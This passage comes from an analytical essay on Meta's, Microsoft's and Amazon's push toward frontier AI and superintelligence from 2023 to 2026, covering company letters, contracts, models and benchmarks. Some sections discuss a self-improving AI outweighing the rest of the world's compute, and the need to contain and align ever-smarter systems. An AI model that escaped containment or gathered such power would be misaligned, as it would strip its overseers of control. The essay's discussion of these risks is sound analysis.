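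On 2 July (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that agents had not progressed as he had expected over the previous four months. In a recording Reuters obtained, he said Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". According to Newsquawk's *Meta (META) CEO Zuckerberg says in internal town hall*, he also said that the share price would be higher without the AI spending and that he expected more benefits within three to six months.

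Wang was more optimistic, saying at the same meeting that Meta's next model had already caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though he didn't specify on which tests. Meta was training that model with about ten times as much compute as it had used for Muse Spark. Wang later wrote on X that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry's agents. That may be true of Zuckerberg's remark about agents, but it can't explain his remark about Meta's own structure. Zuckerberg's account is more believable because he had little to gain from admitting that a reorganisation involving thousands of layoffs had not yet produced results.

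Meta was also renting models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its internal work. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that having a competitive model of its own limited how much those companies could charge. That is a good reason to build a frontier model whether or not Meta is pursuing superintelligence.

### Two letters

Zuckerberg explained in two public letters what he wanted superintelligence for. He published the first, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025, a month after founding the new lab. He wrote, without giving an example, that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight".

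In the short letter, Zuckerberg mainly promised that everyone would have a personal superintelligence to help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with unnamed competitors who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". The vision suited Meta's products well. He predicted that devices such as the glasses Meta sells would become people's main computers, and that people would spend more time "creating and connecting" and less time in productivity software, which is a very small part of Meta's business.

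By the time Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, agents had become the main product. He wrote that everyone would have one working day and night on their health, finances and relationships. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. The word "advertising" doesn't appear in the letter's 6,542 words, according to a count by the marketing news site PPC Land, although Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisements. Zuckerberg also promised a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see a user's information, which would make it harder to use that information to target advertisements.

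In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote two sentences about the dangers of superintelligence, promising to be rigorous about "novel safety concerns". In 2026 he wrote about the dangers at length and argued that most people had misunderstood them. He considered the idea of aligning a single benevolent superintelligence "fundamentally flawed", because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all. He thought the real danger was that a few people, companies or governments, or AI itself, would hold most of the power. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

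The lawyer example works because two good lawyers can largely cancel each other out, but it's much less clear that a million people with superintelligent biologists would cancel out one who wanted to start a pandemic. Zuckerberg's answer was to control dangerous materials, develop cures faster, and change the strategy if harmful examples appeared. Casey Newton objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this gives no protection against a harm too large to learn from. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also thought that Zuckerberg's policy proposals, such as faster approval of data centres, closely matched Meta's commercial interests. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" in an AP report carried by Fortune (2026).

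Zuckerberg's argument about alignment has a similar gap. He wrote that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But wide use shows only that people trust a product, and they can be wrong to trust it, particularly if the harm is slow or hard to see.

The most revealing part of the letter is about AI self-improvement. Zuckerberg wrote that a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. A little arithmetic shows how small that fraction might be. If the system has a share *s* of the compute and nobody else gets its improvements, it outweighs the rest when

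100 × *s* > 1 − *s*,

which is true of any share above about 1%. Zuckerberg's solution was for companies like Meta to build so much compute that they could keep up in self-improvement while giving "the significant majority" to people's own goals. On his own numbers a majority would not be nearly enough, unless everyone's agents received the same improvements quickly. He may have expected that, since he wrote elsewhere in the letter that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Months might be too slow if the system is improving itself quickly.

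Zuckerberg's position on open weights changed less between the letters than it seemed to. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which the commentator Siegler summed up as "Bye bye open source". In 2026 he said that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and soon those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Two months later Meta withheld the weights of its most capable models. These decisions look commercial, because Meta was giving away models that would win over developers while keeping the ones that competed with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best.

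The second letter's one new commitment was that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, and his shares give him most of the votes that elect those directors.

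### Muse and Muse Wonder

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Wang has said that the 2025 letter, which he and the investor Nat Friedman helped to write, outlined something like it. That may be partly hindsight, because the letter never mentions agents. The more immediate inspiration was OpenClaw, an independent agent that became popular in early 2026. Friedman, who had joined the new lab, told his OpenClaw that he wanted to drink more water, and it began checking camera footage to see whether he had and praising him when he did. He found this exciting and frightening, and told Wang that the idea had promise.

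Wang's team had a prototype within a week or two in February. It then spent about seven months making the agent reliable, testing and training more than a hundred abilities one by one. Huxiu reports that fewer than 200 people worked on the product. Muse quickly became the most popular free app in Apple's store, with 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. That is a good start, but because the app is free and Meta can promote it to billions of users, the downloads are weak evidence of whether Muse can repay more than $100 billion.

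On 12 October Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Its announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), called them "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (Bell, 2026) reported the company's claim that it had caught up with the leading labs. Independent results largely supported the claim. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher than Meta's model.

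Meta's researchers also compared scores on the kinds of task they had trained the models for with scores on other kinds. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, would have predicted. Meta attributed this to a larger and stronger base model, which is the model before it is trained on particular tasks. A personal agent needs that kind of breadth because its makers can't foresee everything people will ask it to do. Meta was testing its own models, but the result supports Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that better consumer products would need more general AI.

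Muse became popular before it had the new model, which Meta planned to bring first to paying subscribers. Bosworth had told Kantrowitz in July that "the model itself isn't the value", and that consumers would soon stop caring which model they were using. Muse's popularity in its first weeks suggests that he was at least partly right.

### An assistant business or superintelligence

Much of what Meta calls personal superintelligence is an assistant. Zuckerberg's favourite use of Muse is having it watch him practise martial arts and coach him between rounds, and Wang's agent buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. In July 2025, two weeks before the first letter, Zuckerberg said that Meta's AI would solve "simpler things" than its rivals', in the words of Palazzolo's headline. His second letter makes fairly modest predictions for a world with superintelligence, in which people still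 run small businesses, learn new skills and find plenty of jobs.

Li's warning also fits this interpretation. By Wang's account, she thought Meta would be fine if the model was good. She didn't say the model had to lead to superintelligence. A company could justify a very large computing bill by expecting billions of people to use agents all day.

Some of what Zuckerberg has written makes little sense as marketing for an assistant, though, such as his statement that a self-improving AI could outweigh the rest of the world. He had been discussing rapid self-improvement since at least spring 2025, when it was a topic of his interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who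 will have access to it". He also told Cheeky Pint that superintelligence would help run all of Meta better, which has little to do with selling a consumer agent.

Zuckerberg probably does expect AI to become superhuman, and he probably also uses the word "superintelligence" to make an assistant sound more important. His beliefs and Meta's business plan don't conflict much so far, because both require a frontier model and a lot of compute. They would conflict if Meta had to choose between running agents for customers and using the same chips for AI self-improvement. Zuckerberg wrote that any lab that doesn't give self-improvement a substantial amount of compute will fall behind, but he didn't say how much of Meta's compute would go to it.

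## Microsoft builds its own superintelligence team, 2023 to 2026

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, whereas Mark Zuckerberg was free to start a superintelligence lab at Meta at any time. The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by the computation used in training, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Microsoft's lack of an AGI programme before October 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what its leaders wanted.

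### How the AGI clause worked

The companies' agreements also contained the AGI clause, which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The idea dates from Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes the clause to mean that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. OpenAI's phrase suggests that Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but received no newer ones. Even this narrower restriction would have harmed Microsoft, because its Copilot assistants ran on OpenAI's models, which would have fallen behind within months without newer versions to replace them.

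Only OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). This gave OpenAI a threat it could use in negotiations, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI usually defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that a court would have found hard to apply. The 2023 agreement had a more measurable test, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion.

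The profit test is a crude definition of intelligence, but it makes sense as a term in an investment contract. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion, which presumably made up most of the $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose its claim on new technology only when OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. The columnist Matt Levine had imagined something similar in 2023, with OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them.

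The word "ability" was the weak point, because a system might be able to earn $100 billion long before it earned any of it. OpenAI's board could have used a forecast to argue that a system had that ability, which may be why Microsoft still worried.

OpenAI's insistence on the clause is fairly good evidence that it took AGI seriously, because it needed billions of dollars and still refused to sell its largest backer the technology it expected to be most valuable. The clause also reassured staff and donors that the non-profit would keep control, which gave OpenAI another reason to insist on it. The concession probably seemed minor to Microsoft in 2019, because its senior technologists had dismissed the idea that AGI was near. By 2023 Microsoft had a definition of AGI that protected its money. It evidently took seriously the risk that OpenAI would declare it had reached AGI, even if Microsoft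 did not expect AGI itself.

### The October 2025 agreement and the end of the clause

Microsoft got a chance to renegotiate when OpenAI decided to turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the change, according to testimony reported by GeekWire. The companies signed an outline deal on 11 September 2025 and announced the final agreement on 28 October in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2025). They amended the agreement on 27 April 2026.

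| | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel verifies it | No stated role for AGI |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, with an exception for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and covers models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
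| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred | Allowed, alone or with partners | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | End date not public | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, whatever happens with AGI |

The October deal also left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

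AGI mattered much less under these terms. If the panel verified it, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue but keep access to the models. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway. One remaining limit on Microsoft's own work was a ceiling on computing power, which applied if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration. The companies set that ceiling well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

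Microsoft had considerable bargaining power in these talks and used some of it to secure rights to post-AGI models and the freedom to build AGI itself. These terms suggest that its executives thought AGI was possible, but ordinary legal caution could also explain them, because OpenAI could cut Microsoft off by declaring that it had achieved AGI, which nobody knew how to measure.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved had not changed. The terms they published two months later did not mention AGI. Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, which puts the share at 20%, interpreted it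 the same way. The April amendment also ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, a change that Malik's report dated to July. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had complained about Amazon's deal with OpenAI but had not gone to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

The value of this trade depends on when AGI arrives. Under the October terms, if a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue three years before the new end date. OpenAI gave up that possibility in return for a cap and a free choice of clouds. It may have doubted that an independent panel would agree before 2030 that it had reached AGI, or it may have needed the other clouds more. Microsoft gave up payments that might have continued long after 2030 if AGI never came.

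In September 2026 Brockman said at a product briefing that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have started a dispute over Microsoft's access to every later model. By the time Brockman spoke, such a declaration no longer had any known effect on what OpenAI owed.

### Suleyman arrives from Inflection

Microsoft started hiring people who could build frontier models well before its contract let it compete. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and several researchers from Inflection, the AI start-up he had founded after leaving Google. In this licence-and-hire deal, Microsoft hired Inflection's leading staff and licensed its models without buying the company. Reuters reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million. Later that year, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that the hiring counted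 as a merger and cleared it.

Suleyman first ran Microsoft's consumer AI products, including Copilot. In November 2025 he told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working on "self-sufficiency" for the past year or so. By that account, Microsoft began trying to depend less on OpenAI around the end of 2024, when it still had no right to pursue AGI and had not yet made superintelligence a goal.

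### Humanist superintelligence

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the new agreement with OpenAI, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. He would lead it, and Karén Simonyan, who had also come from Inflection, would be chief scientist. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to build AGI.

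Suleyman said he rejected the idea of a race. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) described his goal as very advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and tends to specialise in particular problems, rather than "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

Suleyman argued that if a system keeps getting smarter than people, its makers have to contain it (restrict what it can do) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). Because the system keeps changing, they would have to keep doing both forever, and so would every other lab and government. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee safety. He proposed building a series of narrower systems, each superhuman in one field, because these would be easier to contain and align.

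Medicine was his main example. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors had diagnosed about 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft's showcase for its own kind of superintelligence also relied on OpenAI's technology. MAI-DxO was an "orchestrator", software that directs other models, and it got its best score using OpenAI's o3.

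This shows a gap in Suleyman's argument. Narrow systems may well be safer, but o3 was a general model that happened to be good at diagnosis. If the best way to build a medical superintelligence is to train a very capable general model and then specialise it, Microsoft still has to build the general model, and most of the control problem remains.

Suleyman was also vague about what he would give up for safety. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible" without causing harm. These views are compatible, but in his statement he named no capability that Microsoft would refuse to build and no test result that would make it stop. Goldman and Kahn called superintelligence "better marketing than science"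 for now.

### Models of its own

In April 2026 Microsoft released its first MAI models of the year, three modest ones that included a model for transcribing speech. Its shares had recently had their worst quarter since 2008. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had positioned the models to reduce its own costs, at a time when investors wanted proof that its AI spending would pay off.

Seven more models followed on 2 June. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that Microsoft was building "a superintelligence lab". The title refers to an organisation that repeatedly improves its models with more compute, better data and better tests. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them at a time. In Microsoft's blind comparisons, people preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model.

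Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* argues that developers can't fully understand a model's behaviour, or credibly improve it, if they don't know what shaped it. The choice may also have had a contractual advantage, because the October 2025 ceiling on computing power would not have applied to a model built without OpenAI's technology.

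Nadella described a less pure approach in a June Stratechery interview with Ben Thompson, *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He said that Microsoft had "all the OpenAI IP" and got some of its performance gains by distilling at the very end. He seems to have meant that Microsoft runs two lines of models, one built from scratch and one derived from OpenAI's work, in which case only the first is self-sufficient.

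Much of the work on MAI models aims to reduce cost. Microsoft lets customers train the models further on records of their own work, and Suleyman wrote that a version tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* says the company is extending this approach to Outlook, PowerPoint and other products, so that small models can do tasks that once needed larger and more expensive ones. The project closest to Suleyman's medical superintelligence is a healthcare model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. The Mayo Clinic will own the model.

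By August 2026 the Superintelligence team had a new leader, Ali Farhadi, the former head of Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Farhadi talked about building frontier models and tuning them for specific industries, with self-sufficiency as a long-term mission. A company could achieve self-sufficiency without building a superintelligence. Self-sufficiency also has a deadline that doesn't depend on AGI, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs out in 2032. When Thompson suggested that time was running out, Nadella agreed and said there were five years left.

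Microsoft did accept weaker Azure results for this work. Thompson recalled that Azure narrowly missed expectations in January 2026, when Nadella said on the earnings call that Microsoft had given more computing power to its own research and applications. This is better evidence of commitment than the team's name, although Nadella didn't say how much of that capacity went to research.

### A quarter of the compute

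On 15 October 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) announced it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. At a staff meeting the same day, Suleyman said the model beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had used only a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI had. Business Insider reported his remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) relays that report in Chinese.

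The comparison rested on private tests of how well each model predicted patterns in data. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that Microsoft gave no public benchmarks or release date. Suleyman was comparing base models, not finished products. GPT-5.6 was also no longer OpenAI's best model, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra six weeks earlier.

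Five weeks later a better comparison became possible. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs report their models' log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) ÷ *N*,

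so a lower score is better. Suleyman replied the same day that Microsoft's model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. By OpenAI's figures GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8. Microsoft was therefore behind OpenAI's newest models by at least a quarter of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

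"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than the one Suleyman made to his staff. The two tests may have used different data, so he could have been right both times. The November score is still impressive for a company that had been free to train models of this size for only about a year.

The claim about computing power is harder to check. It is plausible, because training methods improve quickly and a later model often needs less compute to match an earlier one. But the October 2025 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which other labs lacked. Copying a working method takes much less work than finding one. Suleyman told staff that the comparison used technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. Even if Microsoft did use a quarter of the compute, that doesn't show how well it would have done without OpenAI.

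By Ehsan's figures, Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips for 38 days. That comes to

16,000 × 38 × 24 ≈ 14.6 million chip-hours.

Even at a generous $10 an hour, the run would have cost about $146 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $115.95 billion that Microsoft spent on capital projects in its 2026 financial year. Experiments and salaries would add a good deal to that, but Microsoft could still afford a model like this without being at all sure that it would lead to superintelligence.

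### Nadella's two essays

While Suleyman's division was trying to build a frontier model, Nadella was arguing that most of the value should lie outside such models. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints much of an essay he published on 14 June, twelve days after the launch of MAI-Thinking-1. He wrote that every company needs both the knowledge and judgement of its people and "token capital", meaning AI capability that it builds and owns. He argued that a company should train AI on its own work and keep what the AI learns. By his test, a company controls its AI if it can replace a general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built around that model.

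He also argued that "the political economy will simply not tolerate" a few models absorbing every industry's expertise and taking all the profit. He compared this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while the GDP figures looked fine.

In *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, Battelle (2026) read Nadella's essay as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Nadella's remedy would have companies rely on suppliers like Microsoft. Nadella used the phrase "hill climbing machine", which Suleyman had just used to launch the MAI models.

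On 6 December, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) described the first frontier as building more capable AI and the second, which interested him more, as getting a useful result at the lowest cost. He borrowed the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that people should keep searching for information only until another search costs more than they can expect to gain from it, and he thinks companies should buy intelligence the same way.

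A hypothetical example shows how this works. Suppose a small model processes an insurance claim for 5 cents and gets 96% of claims right, while a frontier model charges $1 and gets 98% right. The frontier model is worth the extra 95 cents only if

0.02 × cost of a mistake > $0.95,

which means that a mistake has to cost more than $47.50. A company should send its small claims to the cheap model and its large ones to the expensive model. Nadella recommends roughly this, with software that sends difficult or high-stakes work to frontier models and routine work to smaller ones.

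Nadella's real example was a system for processing trade claims that the consumer-goods company Unilever built with Microsoft. The team started with a frontier model, recorded how it worked, and then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on the same benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Nadella added that trade claims don't become more complex when a new frontier model comes out.

Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, found the argument strong but convenient for the company that sells Copilot. It is convenient, but Nadella is probably right about routine work. His argument is weaker if he wants to apply it more generally, because companies have designed their current tasks around what people and existing software can do. A much more capable model might be valuable mainly for work that no company does yet. Nadella partly concedes this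 when he writes that cheaper intelligence should lead companies to rethink their workflows entirely.

### Copilot takes on other suppliers

Microsoft was already following some of this advice in its own products. Its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, began offering Anthropic's Claude in October 2024, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, followed in September 2025. In November 2025, two weeks after Suleyman announced his team, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing.

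Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft had been early with software that completed a programmer's lines of code. Then "Anthropic showed up with a model" that could carry out whole coding tasks, and the market moved to that, so GitHub needed Anthropic. By June 2026 Nadella was promising that every Microsoft product would offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, as well as any that customers brought.

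Microsoft builds its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions. If the harness works with any model, Microsoft can change suppliers without rebuilding the product. Switching seems to be harder than Nadella suggested. He told Thompson that Copilot Cowork, an agent for long office tasks that launched on Anthropic's technology, was mostly using GPT models for him. Thompson then checked Microsoft's documentation, which still listed only Anthropic's models.

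### One strategy or a hedge

Most of this fits a single commercial strategy. A company that sells software and computing around AI models does best when the models are cheap and easy to swap. Nadella encourages customers in his essays to think of models that way, and Copilot's harness lets Microsoft switch between them. MAI models help even when customers prefer Claude or GPT, because a supplier can't charge Microsoft much more than it would cost Microsoft to use its own. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity" in July 2026.

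None of this requires superintelligence. Nadella also told Thompson that Microsoft is at its worst when it copies someone else's hit out of envy. When Thompson brought up the Zune, Microsoft's failed music player, Nadella replied that the world hadn't needed one from Microsoft. Microsoft launched its superintelligence team four months after Meta launched its own, and someone at the company might reasonably have asked whether it was repeating that mistake.

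The team is easier to justify as insurance. Nadella's advice depends on several labs having models of similar quality, so that a company can always switch. If one lab got far ahead, perhaps because its AI had begun to improve itself, companies would have no comparable model to switch to, and Microsoft would badly want either its own frontier model or a large share of the winning lab. It has been paying for both. Suleyman clearly takes the possibility of much more capable AI seriously. In the keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI predicts that developers will apply a thousand times more compute to frontier models within a few years, and says that "the scaling laws are holding".

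Microsoft's main strategy works best if models become interchangeable, and it has a hedge in case they don't. The hedge looks like the smaller part of the business so far. In November, Microsoft AI followed MAI-Base-2 with another set of models, under the title *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The title emphasizes price-performance, although the models are meant to be a path to superintelligence.

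Microsoft intends to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners, according to Ehsan, which also suggests that it sees the model mainly as a product. A lab that thought it had the beginnings of a superintelligence would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, particularly if it had promised to keep its AI "subordinate" and "controllable". Microsoft can put conditions in the licence, but a model that other companies hold and can modify is much harder to contain.

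## Amazon, Apple and Alibaba

Google, Meta and Microsoft each decided to build frontier models and described the work as a route to AGI or superintelligence. Amazon, Apple and Alibaba faced similar pressure after ChatGPT came out and had the money to do the same. Amazon tried, fell behind, and invested tens of billions of dollars in other companies' labs. Apple pays Google for a model. Alibaba made AGI its main objective in February 2025, before Meta or Microsoft had a superintelligence team.

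### The team Amazon called "AGI"

Amazon set up its AGI organisation in 2023, in what Fortune (2025) calls a scramble for a language model that could revive its voice assistant, Alexa. Rohit Prasad, formerly Alexa's head scientist, led it, and almost all its other leaders had also come from Alexa. By 2025 the organisation was responsible for the AI behind Alexa and for Nova, the family of models that Amazon sells to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

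Amazon hired some of its best-known researchers through a licence-and-hire deal. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported in June that Amazon was hiring David Luan and four other founders of Adept, a start-up that built AI agents, and licensing Adept's technology. Luan then ran a new AGI lab in San Francisco. When it announced the lab, Amazon promised long-term research but said the initial focus would be on "useful AI agents" that would make customers more productive, a goal many software companies already had without calling it AGI.

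Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, didn't talk as if he were in a race to AGI either. When he launched Nova in December 2024, he said that Amazon's own developers were using Claude, Llama and Mistral models alongside Amazon's. He concluded that "there is never going to be one tool to rule the world" (Fortune, 2024). Ben Thompson of Stratechery noted that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sold databases this way, offering many kinds and letting customers choose. Nova would be one more option for them, and probably the cheapest.

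A year later, Jassy put AI models, chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who had run much of AWS. In the message to staff announcing the change, which Amazon published in December 2025, Jassy referred to "the team we've called 'AGI'" (his quotation marks). Prasad left at the end of the year. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had co-founded the start-up Covariant, took charge of the research team that builds Amazon's base models.

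Luan resigned in February 2026. In a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that "with AGI so close" he had decided to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. Four of the five Adept founders had now left. The post may not give all his reasons, but it is awkward for Amazon that the head of its AGI lab cited the closeness of AGI as a reason to leave.

### One model instead of many

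DeSantis admitted in June 2026 that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to close the gap within a year using Amazon's own chips and data, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

In July Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation and closed its San Francisco lab, which was less than two years old. It also stopped developing most of the Nova family, including the image and video generators and the high-end Premier and Omni models. Omni had launched only the previous December. Existing customers could keep using the models. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that staff called this arrangement "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on".

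Constantin describes the closures as a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. Amazon did retreat in its product range, but it also moved people and computing power into Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research, which was building a single new flagship model. Google had made a similar choice in 2023, when it stopped dividing its chips between two labs. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that building large models "remains one of the most important things we're working on".

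The new flagship, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters and open weights. Amazon (2026) published unusually full test results, which are good but don't put Ergo at the frontier. Ergo succeeded on 65.4% of a set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. That beat every other open-weight model in the comparison and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.8%. The gap was much wider on a set of very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%.

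Ergo beat all other open-weight models on each of Amazon's three internal tests, but on only one of the nine public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came first among open-weight models on the other eight. Amazon argues that its internal tests are more objective because it kept their data out of training. Developers can indeed tune a model to a public test, but a company may also build its model and its private test around the same idea of good work.

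Amazon emphasised the price and speed of its model Ergo, which took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 for an average software task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying that the model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon often builds its own versions of products it also sells for other companies, and Ergo lets it offer an American alternative to the Chinese open-weight models on AWS.

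By then Amazon had largely stopped using the term AGI for this work. It credited Ergo to Frontier Model Research, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, gives DeSantis's title as senior vice president for "foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing". AGI at Amazon seems to have been mainly the name of a department. Some of the people in it surely took the term seriously, and Luan evidently did. But Jassy has not made AGI the company's goal, and Amazon could drop the name without changing what it was trying to sell.

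In October 2026 Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and predicted that AWS would have more than $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. He also expected six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist over the next two or three years, with most companies using several. AWS would do very well in that market because it rents out computing power and sells models from many developers, so it doesn't need any one of them to win.

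### Shares in two competing labs

Amazon has therefore invested in both leading independent labs. The amounts changed quickly in 2026, and the table gives the latest known figures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
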